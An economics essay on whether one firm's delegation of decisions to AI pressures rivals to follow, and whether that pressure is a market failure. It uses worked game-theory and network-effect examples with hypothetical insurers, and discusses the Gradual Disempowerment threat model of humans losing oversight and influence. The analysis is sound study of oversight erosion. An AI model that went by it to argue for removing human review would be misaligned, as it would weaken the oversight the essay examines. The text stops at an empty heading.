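# How one actor's use of AI pressures others to delegate, and whether that pressure is a market failure

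## What it means for one actor's delegation to put pressure on others

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make decisions that people used to make, such as whether to pay an insurance claim or which supplier to buy from. An organisation that delegates such decisions may operate more cheaply or quickly than its rivals, which may then feel they have to do the same. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this pressure is ordinary competition or a market failure, meaning an outcome that some feasible change could improve for everyone.

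Take two insurers that sell the same household policy. At both, employees read every claim and decide whether to pay. Then one of them, call it Alder, lets an AI system approve and reject claims on its own. Alder's cost per claim falls, so it can cut its premiums, and a customer with a burst pipe gets an answer in minutes where it used to take ten days. Some customers of the other insurer, Birch, switch. Birch has changed nothing about how it works, yet it has less business and an awkward choice: keep its reviewers and shrink, accept thinner margins, or let a system decide too. (Alder may also make more mistakes. If customers notice, some of the traffic will run the other way.)

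Lemonade (2026), an insurer built around AI, looks much like Alder. It advertises instant claims processing, and in the third quarter of 2026 it reported 3.52 million customers, 23% more than a year earlier, with fewer employees than four years before. Its expense ratio for handling claims had reached a record low of 5% in the previous quarter. Dimension Labs' *Lemonade Insurance Analysis*, an analytics vendor's study that draws on the company's disclosures, reports that AI takes 96% of first claim reports and that about 55% of claims go through with no person involved. But Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q4 Net Loss of $21.7M as Customer Count Grows* (2026) reports that the company still lost $21.7 million in the last quarter of 2025. Lemonade has also launched new products and entered new states, and its growth figures do not show how many customers came for the automated claims or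 which rivals they left.

### Using AI and removing human judgement

Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person used to make or check. Keeping a human in the loop means that a person must review or approve a decision before it takes effect. Alder has delegated. If Birch buys software that summarises the plumber's report, and an employee reads the summary and decides, Birch has adopted an AI tool but kept a human in the loop. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI would count both as users, so rising adoption is weak evidence of rising delegation.

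A firm can also delegate without announcing it, or even intending to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes what happens when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers trust the output too much and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated approval requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work. If Birch keeps every reviewer but triples the daily quota to match Alder's speed, a person still formally approves each claim, but the AI may in effect be making the decision.

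How strongly the pressure affects human judgement depends on the cost of checking AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, separate the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, from the cost of verifying the result, which depends on limited human time. The first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. A firm can adopt AI for such work and keep its reviewers at little expense. The problem arises in what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone, where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable. An insurer can easily check an AI system's decision on a claim for a stolen bicycle with a receipt, but checking its decision on a disputed back injury means rereading the whole file, so the insurer saves almost nothing.

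### Being worse off and being more inclined to copy

"Pressure" can mean that a rival's delegation hurts Birch, or that it gives Birch more reason to delegate. People often confuse the two. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988), a paper on unemployment, distinguishes them. A spillover occurs when one actor's choice changes how well another fares. Strategic complementarity occurs when one actor doing more of something makes it best for another to do more of it too. Under strategic substitutability, the other's best response is to do less.

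In their notation, V(eᵢ, e) is the payoff to an actor who chooses level eᵢ while all the others choose e. The level can represent the share of decisions that a firm delegates. The spillover is V₂, the change in an actor's payoff when the others raise e, and it is negative if their delegation harms that actor. Complementarity means that V₁₂ is positive, so the extra payoff from delegating a little more rises when others delegate more. The signs of V₂ and V₁₂ are independent of each other.

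Some invented profits show why this matters. Say each insurer earns 100 while both review claims. If only one delegates, it earns 130 and the other earns 60. Alder's move therefore costs Birch 40, a large negative spillover. Before that move, Birch stood to gain 30 by delegating. What it stands to gain afterwards depends on profits when both delegate:

- If each then earns 80, Birch gains 20 by following. Alder's move has *weakened* Birch's incentive to delegate.
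- If each earns 95, Birch gains 35, so the incentive has grown.
- If each earns 110, Birch gains 50, and the two firms end up richer than when they started.

At both 80 and 95, the insurers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by delegating whatever the other does, yet both end up below 100 when they do. But at 80 there is no complementarity. Birch would have delegated even if Alder hadn't, and would have gained more from it. So one firm delegating after another is poor evidence that the first pressured the second.

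Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, built laboratory games for all four combinations of spillover and interaction. They give arms races and conspicuous consumption as cases of complementarity, and shared resources and patent races as typical cases of substitutability, while team effort can be either, depending on whether the members' skills complement each other. An everyday example of each combination:

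| | Others' action raises the gain from doing the same (complementarity) | Others' action lowers the gain from doing the same (substitutability) |
|---|---|---|
| **Others' action helps (positive spillover)** | Bandmates practise more. The guitarist enjoys better concerts, and an hour of the guitarist's own practice now adds more to them. | A neighbour clears most of a shared path. Everyone walks safely, and there is less snow left worth shovelling. |
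| **Others' action harms (negative spillover)** | The front rows stand up at a concert. People behind see less, and gain more by standing. | More boats fish a lake. Each catches less, and another hour on the water pays less. |

The pressure to delegate could work like the lake, though popular accounts nearly always describe it as working like the concert. Cooper and John note that when firms sell an identical product and choose how much to produce, a firm normally responds to a rival's expansion by cutting back, which is substitutability. Potters and Suetens point out that firms competing on price usually follow each other's price changes. Delegation is a decision about costs, and theory does not settle whether one firm's delegation makes others more or less inclined to delegate. Having lost customers, Birch has fewer claims over which to spread the price of an AI system, which weakens its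 reason to buy one. But if customers now compare premiums more closely, each dollar Birch cuts from its costs wins back more of them, which strengthens that reason. Even where complementarity exists, it has to be strong to create a tipping point, a share of adopters above which the remaining actors gain by adopting too. In Cooper and John's model, this requires that, at some level of the others' activity, an actor responds to changes in it at least one for one.

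Complementarity can also encourage restraint, which the word "pressure" obscures. In the experiment, pairs of players cooperated significantly more when their choices were complements. A player who only responds to incentives will partly follow a partner's restraint under complementarity but exploit it under substitutability. By the same logic, if Alder brought its reviewers back, Birch would have less reason to let its own go. However, the experiment used fixed pairs playing a repeated abstract game, and one firm's restraint has much less influence in a market with dozens of insurers.

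### Harm through prices and harm outside them

Cooper and John also prove that spillovers make an equilibrium inefficient when actors can adjust their choices in small steps. But efficiency there counts only the players' payoffs. In the insurers' game, that includes Alder and Birch but not the policyholders, who now pay less. To account for them, economists use an older distinction between technological and pecuniary externalities, which Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) set out in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. A technological externality is a direct effect of one party's action on another's profit or wellbeing, like smoke drifting over a vineyard. A pecuniary externality works only through prices. *A Tale of Two Externalities* gives the example of a Burger King that opens and cuts into the profits of the local McDonald's, which can still make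 as many burgers as before. Technological externalities generally make a competitive market inefficient, but pecuniary ones by themselves do not, because one side's loss from a price change is the other side's gain. Greenwald and Stiglitz add an important qualification, which is that price effects can cause a net loss when there is monopoly, imperfect information or missing markets.

Information is notoriously imperfect in insurance markets. According to the shareholder letter quoted in Insurance Journal, Lemonade's models can "identify attractive risks". Dimension Labs notes that the company's retention rate fell from 87% to 85%, which Lemonade attributed partly to not renewing policies that failed its underwriting criteria. If drivers rejected by an AI system then apply to Birch, Birch faces a riskier pool of applicants as well as a cheaper competitor. This effect comes from choosing and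 pricing customers, where insurers have long used statistical models, and would not arise from automated claims handling alone.

### The argument about displacement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) is a large part of why this question is prominent in AI safety. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the paper argues that competition removes that need. Companies that keep strict human oversight would probably fall well behind those that cede control to AI, perhaps so far that they could no longer compete. The paper expects that in every domain, anyone who resists this pressure would eventually be displaced by those who give in.

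Laid out as steps, with the status of each, the argument runs:

1. AI systems come to make better and faster decisions than people about matters such as investment and supply chains. This is empirical, and the answer varies by task.
2. Strict oversight costs a firm more than it saves by catching errors. This is empirical too. Kulveit and colleagues support their passage on competition with two books about AI and business, and offer no data on what oversight costs.
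3. Customers and investors move to the firms that drop oversight. Also empirical: it depends on whether buyers can see the difference, whether they care, and what the law requires.
4. Firms with oversight abandon it or go under. Researchers can observe this, but the two outcomes call for different data. If overseers simply fail, AI makes a growing share of decisions even though no manager ever changed course.
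5. Institutions that depend less on people serve them less well. This is mostly theory. As Kulveit and colleagues say themselves, nobody has ever seen an economy without that dependence.
6. People do not manage to coordinate a halt, because companies that profit from AI gain influence over politics and culture. This is a political forecast.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, and other findings are easily mistaken for support for it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of automation, says that "No firm can afford to be the one that holds back", but it is about replacing workers, which a firm can do while people still check what the machines produce. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, is more relevant. It treats whether a competitive company could run with no human oversight as a question of technical feasibility, with boards and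 other overseers remaining essential as long as humans are at least competitive at some tasks, including monitoring. That seems right as far as it goes, and it means that the second step could be true for stolen-bicycle claims while being false for contested injury claims.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people will do almost none of the work but questions how strong the competition will be. Its author expects a small number of leading AI companies and states, which can sustain cooperation because they deal with each other repeatedly. The author also argues that people who let AI systems make money for them without oversight can still own the money, so the likelier result is extreme wealth and power for a few people. Much of this depends on the AI being aligned, meaning that it pursues what its users want, and the author concedes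 that competition is far more dangerous if it isn't. The argument about cooperation fits a handful of AI developers better than insurers, who are numerous and mostly cannot watch each other's claims departments.

### Inefficiency or ordinary competition

Catalini and colleagues give a clear version of the view that the pressure is inefficient. They call the present arrangement, with humans in the loop, unstable. As checking falls behind, it becomes rational for each firm to deploy systems it has not verified, because the firm keeps the gains while the risk of bad output falls on everyone. Automating junior work also removes the training that produces capable reviewers. Alder and Birch may both want experienced claims handlers in ten years, but neither has much reason to pay to train them. The remedy Catalini and colleagues favour includes liability rules that make firms bear the risk of bad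 output. They use a theoretical model to describe how the harm could arise, but they do not measure its size.

On the other reading, Alder's customers pay less and get their money sooner, and Birch's lost business is not a separate harm. Writing about technology markets, the economists Stephen Margolis and Stan Liebowitz warned against treating such effects as market failures. Early in the twentieth century, Arthur Pigou proposed taxing industries with rising costs because each extra purchase raised the price for all other buyers. Other economists replied that the higher price was a transfer from buyers to producers, with no loss to society as a whole, and that the tax would itself do harm. Taxing Alder for the customers Birch lost would make the same mistake, and policyholders would pay for it. Some people also doubt that the reviewers were worth having. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*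 mentions commentators who want the law to push humans out of the loop in some areas because they think oversight creates more problems than it solves.

Under either reading, Birch is worse off and may well copy Alder, so neither fact shows which reading is right. Error rates with and without review would help, as would records of who pays for the errors. Alder bears most of the cost if claimants it wrongly refuses can recover their losses, but not if they give up or turn to public hospitals.

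One test for complementarity is the reaction slope, which is how much an actor's own adoption rises when it expects its rivals' adoption to be one percentage point higher. Researchers can estimate it by telling some firms how many competitors use AI and observing what those firms do. A steep slope may reflect learning more than pressure, since a manager who hears that half the industry uses a tool may conclude that the tool works. Another test is to ask people whether they would support a rule that made everyone stop delegating at once. A firm that delegates but would vote for such a rule is behaving like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. But Alder and Birch would probably also vote for a ban on discounts, at their customers' expense, so policyholders' answers matter at least as much.

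## Network-effect and coordination models of adoption

Alder's delegation makes Birch more inclined to delegate only if it changes what Birch would gain by delegating. One way this can happen is through a network effect, in which a product or practice becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Economists developed the theory in the 1980s with telephones, video recorders and computers in mind. It shows how an industry can settle on a practice that all its members would leave if they could move together, which economists call a coordination failure. But in its textbook form the theory predicts that too few people will adopt a new technology, whereas critics of delegation fear that too many will delegate.

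### Expectations that make themselves true

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe three sources of network effects. A telephone is worth more when more people have one. A computer is worth more when many people own the same kind, because programmers write more software for it. And a car is worth more when many mechanics know how to repair it, which is partly why foreign carmakers at first sold poorly in the United States. Their model runs as follows:

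1. Buyers form a shared expectation, yᵉ, of how many people will belong to each product's network.
2. A buyer is willing to pay r + v(yᵉ). Here r is the product's worth on its own, which varies between buyers up to a maximum of A. The value of the network, v, is the same for everyone and rises with the network's size, though by less and less.
3. Firms choose how much to sell, taking as given both the buyers' expectations and their rivals' sales. If all firms together sell z units, firm i can charge A + v(yᵢᵉ) − z.
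4. Buyers compare the prices with what they are willing to pay, and buy one product or none.
5. The result counts as an equilibrium only if the expectations in step 1 turn out to be correct.

If all the products work together, they form one network and the model has a single equilibrium. If they don't, it can have several. Take two firms, with A = 1 and v(y) = 3y/(1 + y). Katz and Shapiro set production costs to zero, in which case each firm does best by selling a quantity equal to its price. With these invented numbers, their equations give:

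| Products and expectations | Firm 1's sales | Firm 2's sales | Combined profit | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Incompatible, buyers expect equal networks | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Incompatible, buyers expect firm 1 to be twice as big | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Incompatible, buyers expect only firm 1 to survive | 1.37 | 0 | 1.87 | 0.93 |

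The two incompatible products are equally good throughout. Firm 1 dominates in the bottom row only because buyers expect it to. Firm 2, with no expected network, could attract a customer only at a price below zero, so it sells nothing, as buyers expected. Firm 1 also earns 1.87 there, against 1.00 if the products were compatible, so it would resist compatibility even though consumers and firm 2 would together gain more than it lost. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations generally tend to resist compatibility in this way.

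None of these buyers is under pressure the way Birch is, because someone who buys neither product gets zero however many others buy. Each person's adoption makes adopting more attractive to others (complementarity), but it benefits other adopters and doesn't hurt those who stay out. A person deciding whether to join ignores the benefit to existing members, so the network ends up too small. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this literature, conclude that subsidizing a newcomer is worthwhile if the gain to other users is larger than the gap between the newcomer's cost and what they would pay. An economist who applied this unchanged to delegation would recommend paying firms to delegate.

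### Technologies with and without an owner

Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, compared two incompatible technologies competing for buyers who arrive in two waves. Which one wins depends on whether either has a sponsor, a firm with property rights in the technology. A sponsor can sell to the first wave at a loss and recover it from the second wave, which will want to join the same network. When many suppliers sell an unowned technology, none of them can count on those later profits, so they all sell at cost.

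Suppose technology A costs 4 per buyer now and 7 later, while B costs 7 now and 5 later. Buyers in the second wave will pay 3 extra to share a network with the first. Following the version of the model in Farrell and Klemperer's survey:

- If neither has a sponsor, the first wave sees prices of 4 and 7 and chooses A. The second wave follows.
- If only B has a sponsor, that firm knows it could later charge 10, which is A's cost plus the 3 extra, and make a profit of 5. It can therefore offer B for as little as 2 now, and wins.
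- If both have sponsors, A's owner expects a later profit of only 1 and can go no lower than 3. B wins again, although A would have been cheaper over the two waves combined, at 11 against 12.

When two technologies compete, the one that is better today has the advantage if neither has an owner, and the one that will be better later has it if both do. If only one has an owner, it has the advantage and can win even if it is inferior. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that owners usually foresee and finance future profits as well as the model requires, and they expect early prices to reflect later efficiency too weakly. The laboratory study *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) found that buyers behaved much as the theory predicts, but its evidence for the model as a whole was mixed.

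The case where only one technology has a sponsor looks the most relevant to delegation. An AI vendor owns its system and can sell it cheaply until customers depend on it. Nobody owns the practice of having people review decisions, so no firm could subsidise it now and recover the money from its users later. If network effects matter here at all, they give AI systems an advantage that doesn't depend on how well those systems make decisions.

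### Inertia, momentum and stranded users

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied how an industry chooses between a new technology and one that already has users. The industry can show excess inertia, keeping the old technology when switching would be better for everyone taken together, or excess momentum, switching when that would leave them worse off overall.

In Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, firms never get stuck with the worse technology if they choose one after another, share the same preferences and know this about each other. The first firm switches because it can work out that the rest will follow. This reasoning weakens once firms are unsure of each other's preferences. Farrell and Klemperer also consider it unreliable with many firms, because it needs a long chain of inference about what each firm will expect the next to do. Farrell and Saloner later compared hesitant adopters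 to horses tied together, none of which can set off alone, and to penguins that want to fish but would each rather another jumped in first in case there are predators.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, add a gradual transition. Early switchers have few people to share the new technology with and bear a disproportionate share of the temporary disadvantage, which can cause excess inertia. But when newcomers choose the new technology, they leave users of the old one stranded in a network that has stopped growing. Newcomers have no reason to consider that loss, which can cause excess momentum.

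Farrell and Klemperer set out the simplest version, in which one group is already committed to the old technology and another is still free to choose. The newcomers gain G by choosing the new technology instead of joining the old one, and the old users lose L when the newcomers don't join them. Newcomers switch whenever G is above zero, but switching raises the two groups' total benefit only if G is greater than L. Excess momentum occurs when G is between zero and L.

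Suppose there are as many new insurers as established ones. The established insurers employ claims reviewers and earn 10 each as long as the new insurers do too, because the whole industry then trains and recruits reviewers. If the new insurers delegate to AI instead, the established ones have to find and train reviewers alone and earn only 6 each. Each new insurer earns 8 with reviewers and 9 with AI, so the new insurers delegate. Each of them gains 1 and each established insurer loses 4, so combined earnings fall by 3 for each pair of new and established insurers. If new insurers earned 13 with AI, each would gain 5 by delegating. Each established insurer would still lose 4, but combined earnings would rise by 1 per pair.

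This model is the closest in the classic literature to the situation of an actor who keeps a human in the loop, because other people's adoption harms those who don't adopt. Unlike the basic network model, it can justify worrying about too much delegation. But the two-group version assumes that established users never switch and that newcomers coordinate perfectly among themselves. Farrell and Klemperer note that excess inertia becomes possible again with more groups. The stranding loss must also be real, which is harder to establish than it may seem.

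### The same harm with opposite verdicts

In a simple model, many identical organisations each choose between keeping humans in the loop and delegating to AI, and n is the share that delegate. An organisation that keeps humans gets 10 − 8n, which is 10 if all the others keep humans and 2 if all the others delegate. An organisation that delegates gets a fixed 6 in one version of the model and 2 + 12n in the other, where the payoff grows with n because AI systems work better with other AI systems.

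| Share delegating | Keeping humans pays | Delegating pays (fixed) | Delegating pays (growing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |

With the fixed payoff, the tipping point is 0.5. Each organisation does better with humans below that point and by delegating above it. Both extremes are stable, but each organisation gets 10 when all keep humans and 6 when all delegate. With the growing payoff, the tipping point is 0.4 and universal delegation gives each organisation 14, so the industry would be worse off staying with humans.

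An organisation that keeps its reviewers suffers exactly the same losses in both situations. Its managers could give the same sincere account of falling behind, and nothing in that account would reveal whether the change was good or bad. Its *inclination to copy* does differ. Each extra ten percentage points of delegation raises the gain from delegating by 0.8 with the fixed payoff and by 2 with the growing one. The stronger complementarity therefore belongs to the case where delegation makes everyone better off, and someone who took a steep reaction slope as a sign of harm would draw the wrong conclusion. (These payoffs also leave out customers, who may gain or lose in either case.)

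This example differs from the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, where each insurer wanted to delegate whatever the other did, so an agreement to hold back would have needed policing. Here, an organisation has no reason to delegate while the others keep humans in the loop, because it would get 6 or 2 instead of 10. If everyone had already delegated at the fixed payoff, a rule that moved them all back at once would therefore need no further enforcement. For the same reason, no organisation starts delegating alone, so something has to push the industry past its tipping point.

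Better technology could do that. If delegation pays a fixed amount d, the tipping point is (10 − d)/8. At d = 6, half the industry has to delegate before the rest follow, but at d = 9 an eighth is enough. Once d passes 10, everyone delegates whatever the others do, and everyone is better off than under universal human review. In this example, the industry can end up in an inferior all-AI outcome only while d is between 2 and 10, when AI is good enough to spread but not yet as good as the human review it replaces.

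### How an industry ends up in one outcome

When two outcomes are both stable, the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs. The same problem arises in coordination models of AI adoption, such as Banerjee and Wang's (2026), and there are several answers to it in the older literature.

History is one of them. The economist Brian Arthur modelled adopters who arrive in sequence and care about how many people have already chosen each technology. Suppose the first adopter prefers A. The second prefers B but would be its only user, so also takes A. Each later adopter has a stronger reason to choose A because its network is larger, even if nearly all of them would have preferred B. Farrell and Klemperer call this excess early power. In the example above with the growing payoff, a temporary subsidy that got 45% of organisations to delegate would be enough to bring in the rest, and they would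 keep delegating after the subsidy ended.

Buyers' expectations can decide an outcome that would otherwise depend on past adoption. Saloner (1988), in *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*, explains how a computer maker could succeed where others would fail simply because buyers believed it would. If a maker begins to lose market share and buyers expect this to continue, software firms may turn away from it, which drives away more buyers. Saloner suggests that the Beta videocassette format lost to VHS in this way. He adds that merely announcing a future product can decide the outcome, because some buyers wait for it and the rival grows more slowly. By the same reasoning, a confident forecast that most firms will soon run on AI agents could help to bring that about. With the fixed payoff, an organisation that expects 60% of the others to delegate compares 5.2 with 6 and delegates.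 If all the organisations share that expectation, more than 60% will delegate.

Large organisations have more influence than small ones because their decisions change everyone else's incentives. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that markets with at least one concentrated layer are less likely to get caught in a pure coordination trap. Public standards can also help. Inventors had a working fax machine design in 1843, but according to one history cited in their survey, incompatible systems held fax back until manufacturers agreed on a standard in the late 1970s.

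Caution may also determine which outcome organisations reach. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the idea of risk dominance. Of two stable outcomes, the risk-dominant one involves the choice that does better when a player has no idea what others will do. In the tipping example, this is the choice with the higher payoff if half of the others delegate. Keeping humans then gives a payoff of 6, so delegating is safer if its fixed payoff, d, is above 6. But everyone would get 10 if all kept humans, so for any d between 6 and 10, cautious organisations would move towards the outcome that is worse for them.

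Risk dominance also affects whether firms that have delegated can return to human review. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz in which each adopter picks a date to switch, but random delays mean nobody hits it exactly. The model can be applied to two firms that have both delegated and earn 7 each, but would earn 10 each if both returned to human review. A firm that returns first earns 2, losing 5 until the other follows, while a firm that returns second gives up only 3 during the delay. If each is equally likely to be first, each prefers to aim for a slightly later date than the other, so neither ever returns, even if both sincerely agreed to. Two identical firms can overcome this obstacle only if the outcome they are leaving does not risk-dominate the one they are switching to.

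### Where delegation could have network effects

These models apply only if one organisation's delegation changes the value of delegation or human review to another. For example, if repair firms and hospitals bill insurers through AI agents that settle disputes in seconds, they may offer discounts for immediate answers or stop staffing the telephone line that Birch's reviewers use. Farrell and Klemperer describe a similar effect in recorded music. As compact discs spread, vinyl records became harder to find, so people who had been content with a record player had less to play on it.

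Technical standards for agents could have the same effect if software makers stop building tools for human staff. However, Katz and Shapiro's analysis suggests that a firm can sometimes avoid this by building an adapter without its rivals' consent, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's. An insurer could use an adapter to connect a person to the channel that other firms' agents use, but the person would still be too slow if the other side won't wait an hour for an answer.

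The supply of skilled reviewers resembles the supply of car mechanics in Katz and Shapiro's example. The fewer insurers employ reviewers, the fewer people train for the work, which makes it harder for the remaining employers to hire. Catalini and colleagues' argument about lost junior training also implies a shortage. In the short run, though, the effect is probably the opposite, because when Alder dismisses forty experienced reviewers, Birch can hire them more cheaply and has more reason to keep humans in the loop. This advantage may last several years before the shortage arrives.

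All of this is conjecture about AI, supported by analogy with older products, and even for those products the evidence is less clear than the theory. Farrell and Klemperer report an estimate that the installed base accounted for up to 30% of the price of the leading spreadsheet program in the late 1980s. They also warn that a product's unobserved quality can look like a network effect in such estimates, and that network effects are hard to distinguish from learning, as is a steep reaction slope.

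The analogy looks weak in other respects. A policyholder with a burst pipe has no reason to care how other insurers decide their claims, and Alder's system never has to exchange a file with Birch's. Insurers can also adopt AI partially. Birch can delegate stolen-bicycle claims while people decide back-injury claims, much as many households once owned both a video recorder and a DVD player, which made the competition between the formats less intense. Partial adoption makes the market less likely to tip suddenly.

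One example in Farrell and Klemperer's survey is closer to the insurers' case. A shop that starts to accept credit cards takes customers from its rivals, and may hurt those that refuse cards more than those that accept them. Each shop's adoption then raises the others' incentive to adopt, though it benefits none of them. The survey counts something as a network effect only if adoption both raises others' incentive to adopt and benefits other adopters, so this case doesn't qualify. Competition for customers can therefore create pressure to copy without any network effect.

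### Whether a network effect is a market failure

In *Network Externality*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1994) accept that network effects exist and matter, but they object to calling them externalities, a word they reserve for cases where the market fails. They argue that such failures are "theoretically fragile and empirically undocumented", and they develop this argument further in a companion paper.

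Many supposed network externalities work only through prices. If more people buy computers and chips become cheaper as a result, computer buyers benefit from each other's purchases, but the cause lies in the chip industry. If that industry works efficiently, there is nothing to correct, and if it doesn't, subsidizing computers doesn't address the source of the problem. The same applies to Birch's reviewers. If they become scarce because firms that train them lose them to firms that don't, the failure is in the market for training, and paying for training would address it more directly than taxing delegation.

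People can also deal with network effects privately. An owner who controls access to a network profits from making it more valuable, so they have reason to price membership below cost when new members benefit the old ones. Where there is no owner, the people affected can sometimes bargain. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of a family that persuades the grandparents to buy a VHS recorder so they can exchange tapes of the children. Large insurers and the hospital chains they deal with could likewise agree to keep a human contact available, if both valued it.

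Finally, Liebowitz and Margolis trace many of the dramatic results to the models' assumptions. Theorists often fix the number of possible users in advance and let costs fall, or benefits rise, without limit as the network grows. Under these assumptions, one network has to take the whole market, and the only open question is which one. If costs eventually rise with size, as they think happens with many products, several networks can coexist.

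Farrell and Klemperer agree that a network effect is an externality only if nobody has taken it into account, and that when two networks compete, one more adopter can leave everyone else better or worse off overall. They are less persuaded by the other arguments. They point out that falling prices in a competitive industry usually reflect real economies of scale, and that a larger network can attract more varied products as well as cheaper ones. They also note that bargaining is difficult when there are many parties or when the parties know things about themselves that others don't.

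They also show why an owner may not solve the problem. Suppose three groups each value a shared system at 5, and it costs 10 to supply but works only if all three agree. The system is worth building because its total value is 15. To give each group the right incentive, the owner has to charge it the cost minus the benefit its agreement brings to the other two, which is 10 − 10 = 0. The owner collects nothing and loses 10. In general, such prices cover the cost only when the system is worth no more than it costs. Real owners therefore charge more, so too few people join.

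Liebowitz and Margolis found that software products with better reviews tended to win, which suggests that buyers were not trapped. The economist Timothy Bresnahan replied that this held only in the rare periods when a market was open to newcomers. Farrell and Klemperer judge that the available studies do not settle whether the outcomes were efficient.

This objection does not rule out a market failure in delegation. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership usually prevents the failure, and in their model an unowned network ends up too small. An AI system and its agent protocols may well have an owner, but nobody owns the loose network of firms that train, employ and exchange human reviewers. If that network has benefits that prices don't reflect, their reasoning implies that it will shrink too far. If its benefits come only through wages and hiring costs in markets that otherwise work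 well, Birch's difficulties are an ordinary result of lower demand for human reviewers, not a market failure.

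## Models of market rivalry, and when the pressure lowers welfare

In standard models of competition between a few firms with no network effect, losing customers to Alder often makes Birch less keen to delegate. In the same models, two firms can both lose by delegating while their customers gain more than the firms lose.

### Two insurers that compete for customers

In Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model, each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rival's sales as given. The price then settles where customers buy everything on offer. Suppose the price of a policy is 100 minus the total number sold. A policy costs 40 to provide with human review and 28 without it, and switching to AI costs a firm 250.

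In equilibrium, a firm with unit cost c, facing a rival with unit cost k, sells (100 − 2c + k)/3 policies. Its margin on each policy equals the number it sells, so its profit is that number squared, minus any switching cost. This gives three outcomes:

- If both insurers keep their reviewers, each sells 20 policies at a price of 60 and earns 400.
- If only Alder delegates, it sells 28 and Birch sells 16, at a price of 56. Alder earns 784 − 250 = 534, and Birch earns 256.
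- If both delegate, each sells 24 at a price of 52 and earns 576 − 250 = 326.

The insurers are again in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up worse off than before. But an insurer gains 134 by delegating if its rival still uses reviewers, and only 70 if its rival has already switched. AI saves 12 on every policy, and Birch has 20 policies before Alder delegates and 16 afterwards. Alder's delegation costs Birch 144 and also reduces what Birch would gain by following. If switching cost 350, one insurer would delegate and the other would keep its reviewers.

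This result need not depend on firms choosing quantities. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) shows that firms' actions can be complements or substitutes whether the firms compete on price or quantity. With linear demand, for example, price competition produces complementarity.

However, complementarity in prices doesn't imply complementarity in delegation. Suppose customers buy 40 policies in total, and each insurer sells 20 policies, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. With human review, each again charges 60, sells 20 policies and earns 400. Switching costs 100 this time. If Alder alone delegates, it cuts its price to 52, and Birch responds by cutting its own price to 56. Alder earns 476 and Birch earns 256. If Birch delegates too, both charge 48 and earn 300. The gain from delegating is therefore 76 for Alder but only 44 for Birch, even though Birch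 also cut its price, because Alder's delegation again leaves Birch with only 16 customers.

A firm that expects its rival to respond with a price cut may also decide not to delegate. If Birch kept its price at 60, Alder could earn 676 by delegating, before paying for the switch. Birch's price cut reduces this to 576. At a switching cost of 200, Alder would delegate if it expected Birch to keep its price at 60, but not if it expected the cut. Bulow and colleagues find more generally that firms whose actions are complements invest too little in fixed costs for the same reason.

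### Counting the customers

Consumer surplus is the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. In the Cournot game it equals half the square of the number of policies sold. Adding it to the insurers' profits, with the switching cost back at 250, gives:

| | Price | Combined profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither insurer delegates | 60 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
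| One delegates | 56 | 790 | 968 | 1,758 |
| Both delegate | 52 | 652 | 1,152 | 1,804 |

When both delegate, the insurers together lose 148 and customers gain 352, so total surplus rises by 204. Both insurers would favor a rule requiring everyone to keep human reviewers, which would work for them much like a price-fixing agreement.

The direction of this result doesn't depend on the figure of 250. If the cost of switching is below 176, the insurers and their customers both gain. Between 176 and 320, both insurers delegate and lose. Between 320 and 384, only one delegates. Total surplus is above 1,600 in all these cases. Between 384 and 408, neither insurer delegates, although total surplus would be higher if one did. Competition in this game never pushes the insurers into delegation that leaves firms and customers together worse off than under human review, and it sometimes produces too little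 delegation.

But the total covers only the insurers and their customers. If delegation also causes an unpriced harm to others of more than 204, it lowers welfare overall. That threshold is 4.25 for each of the 48 policies, about a third of the 12 that the insurer saves on each. A public hospital that treats people whose claims an AI system wrongly refused might bear such a cost. If Alder had to pay the 4.25 per policy, it would earn 383 as the only insurer to delegate, less than the 400 it earns with reviewers, so it would keep them. Delegation can lower welfare here only because the insurers don't pay for the harm.

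### A contest for a fixed prize

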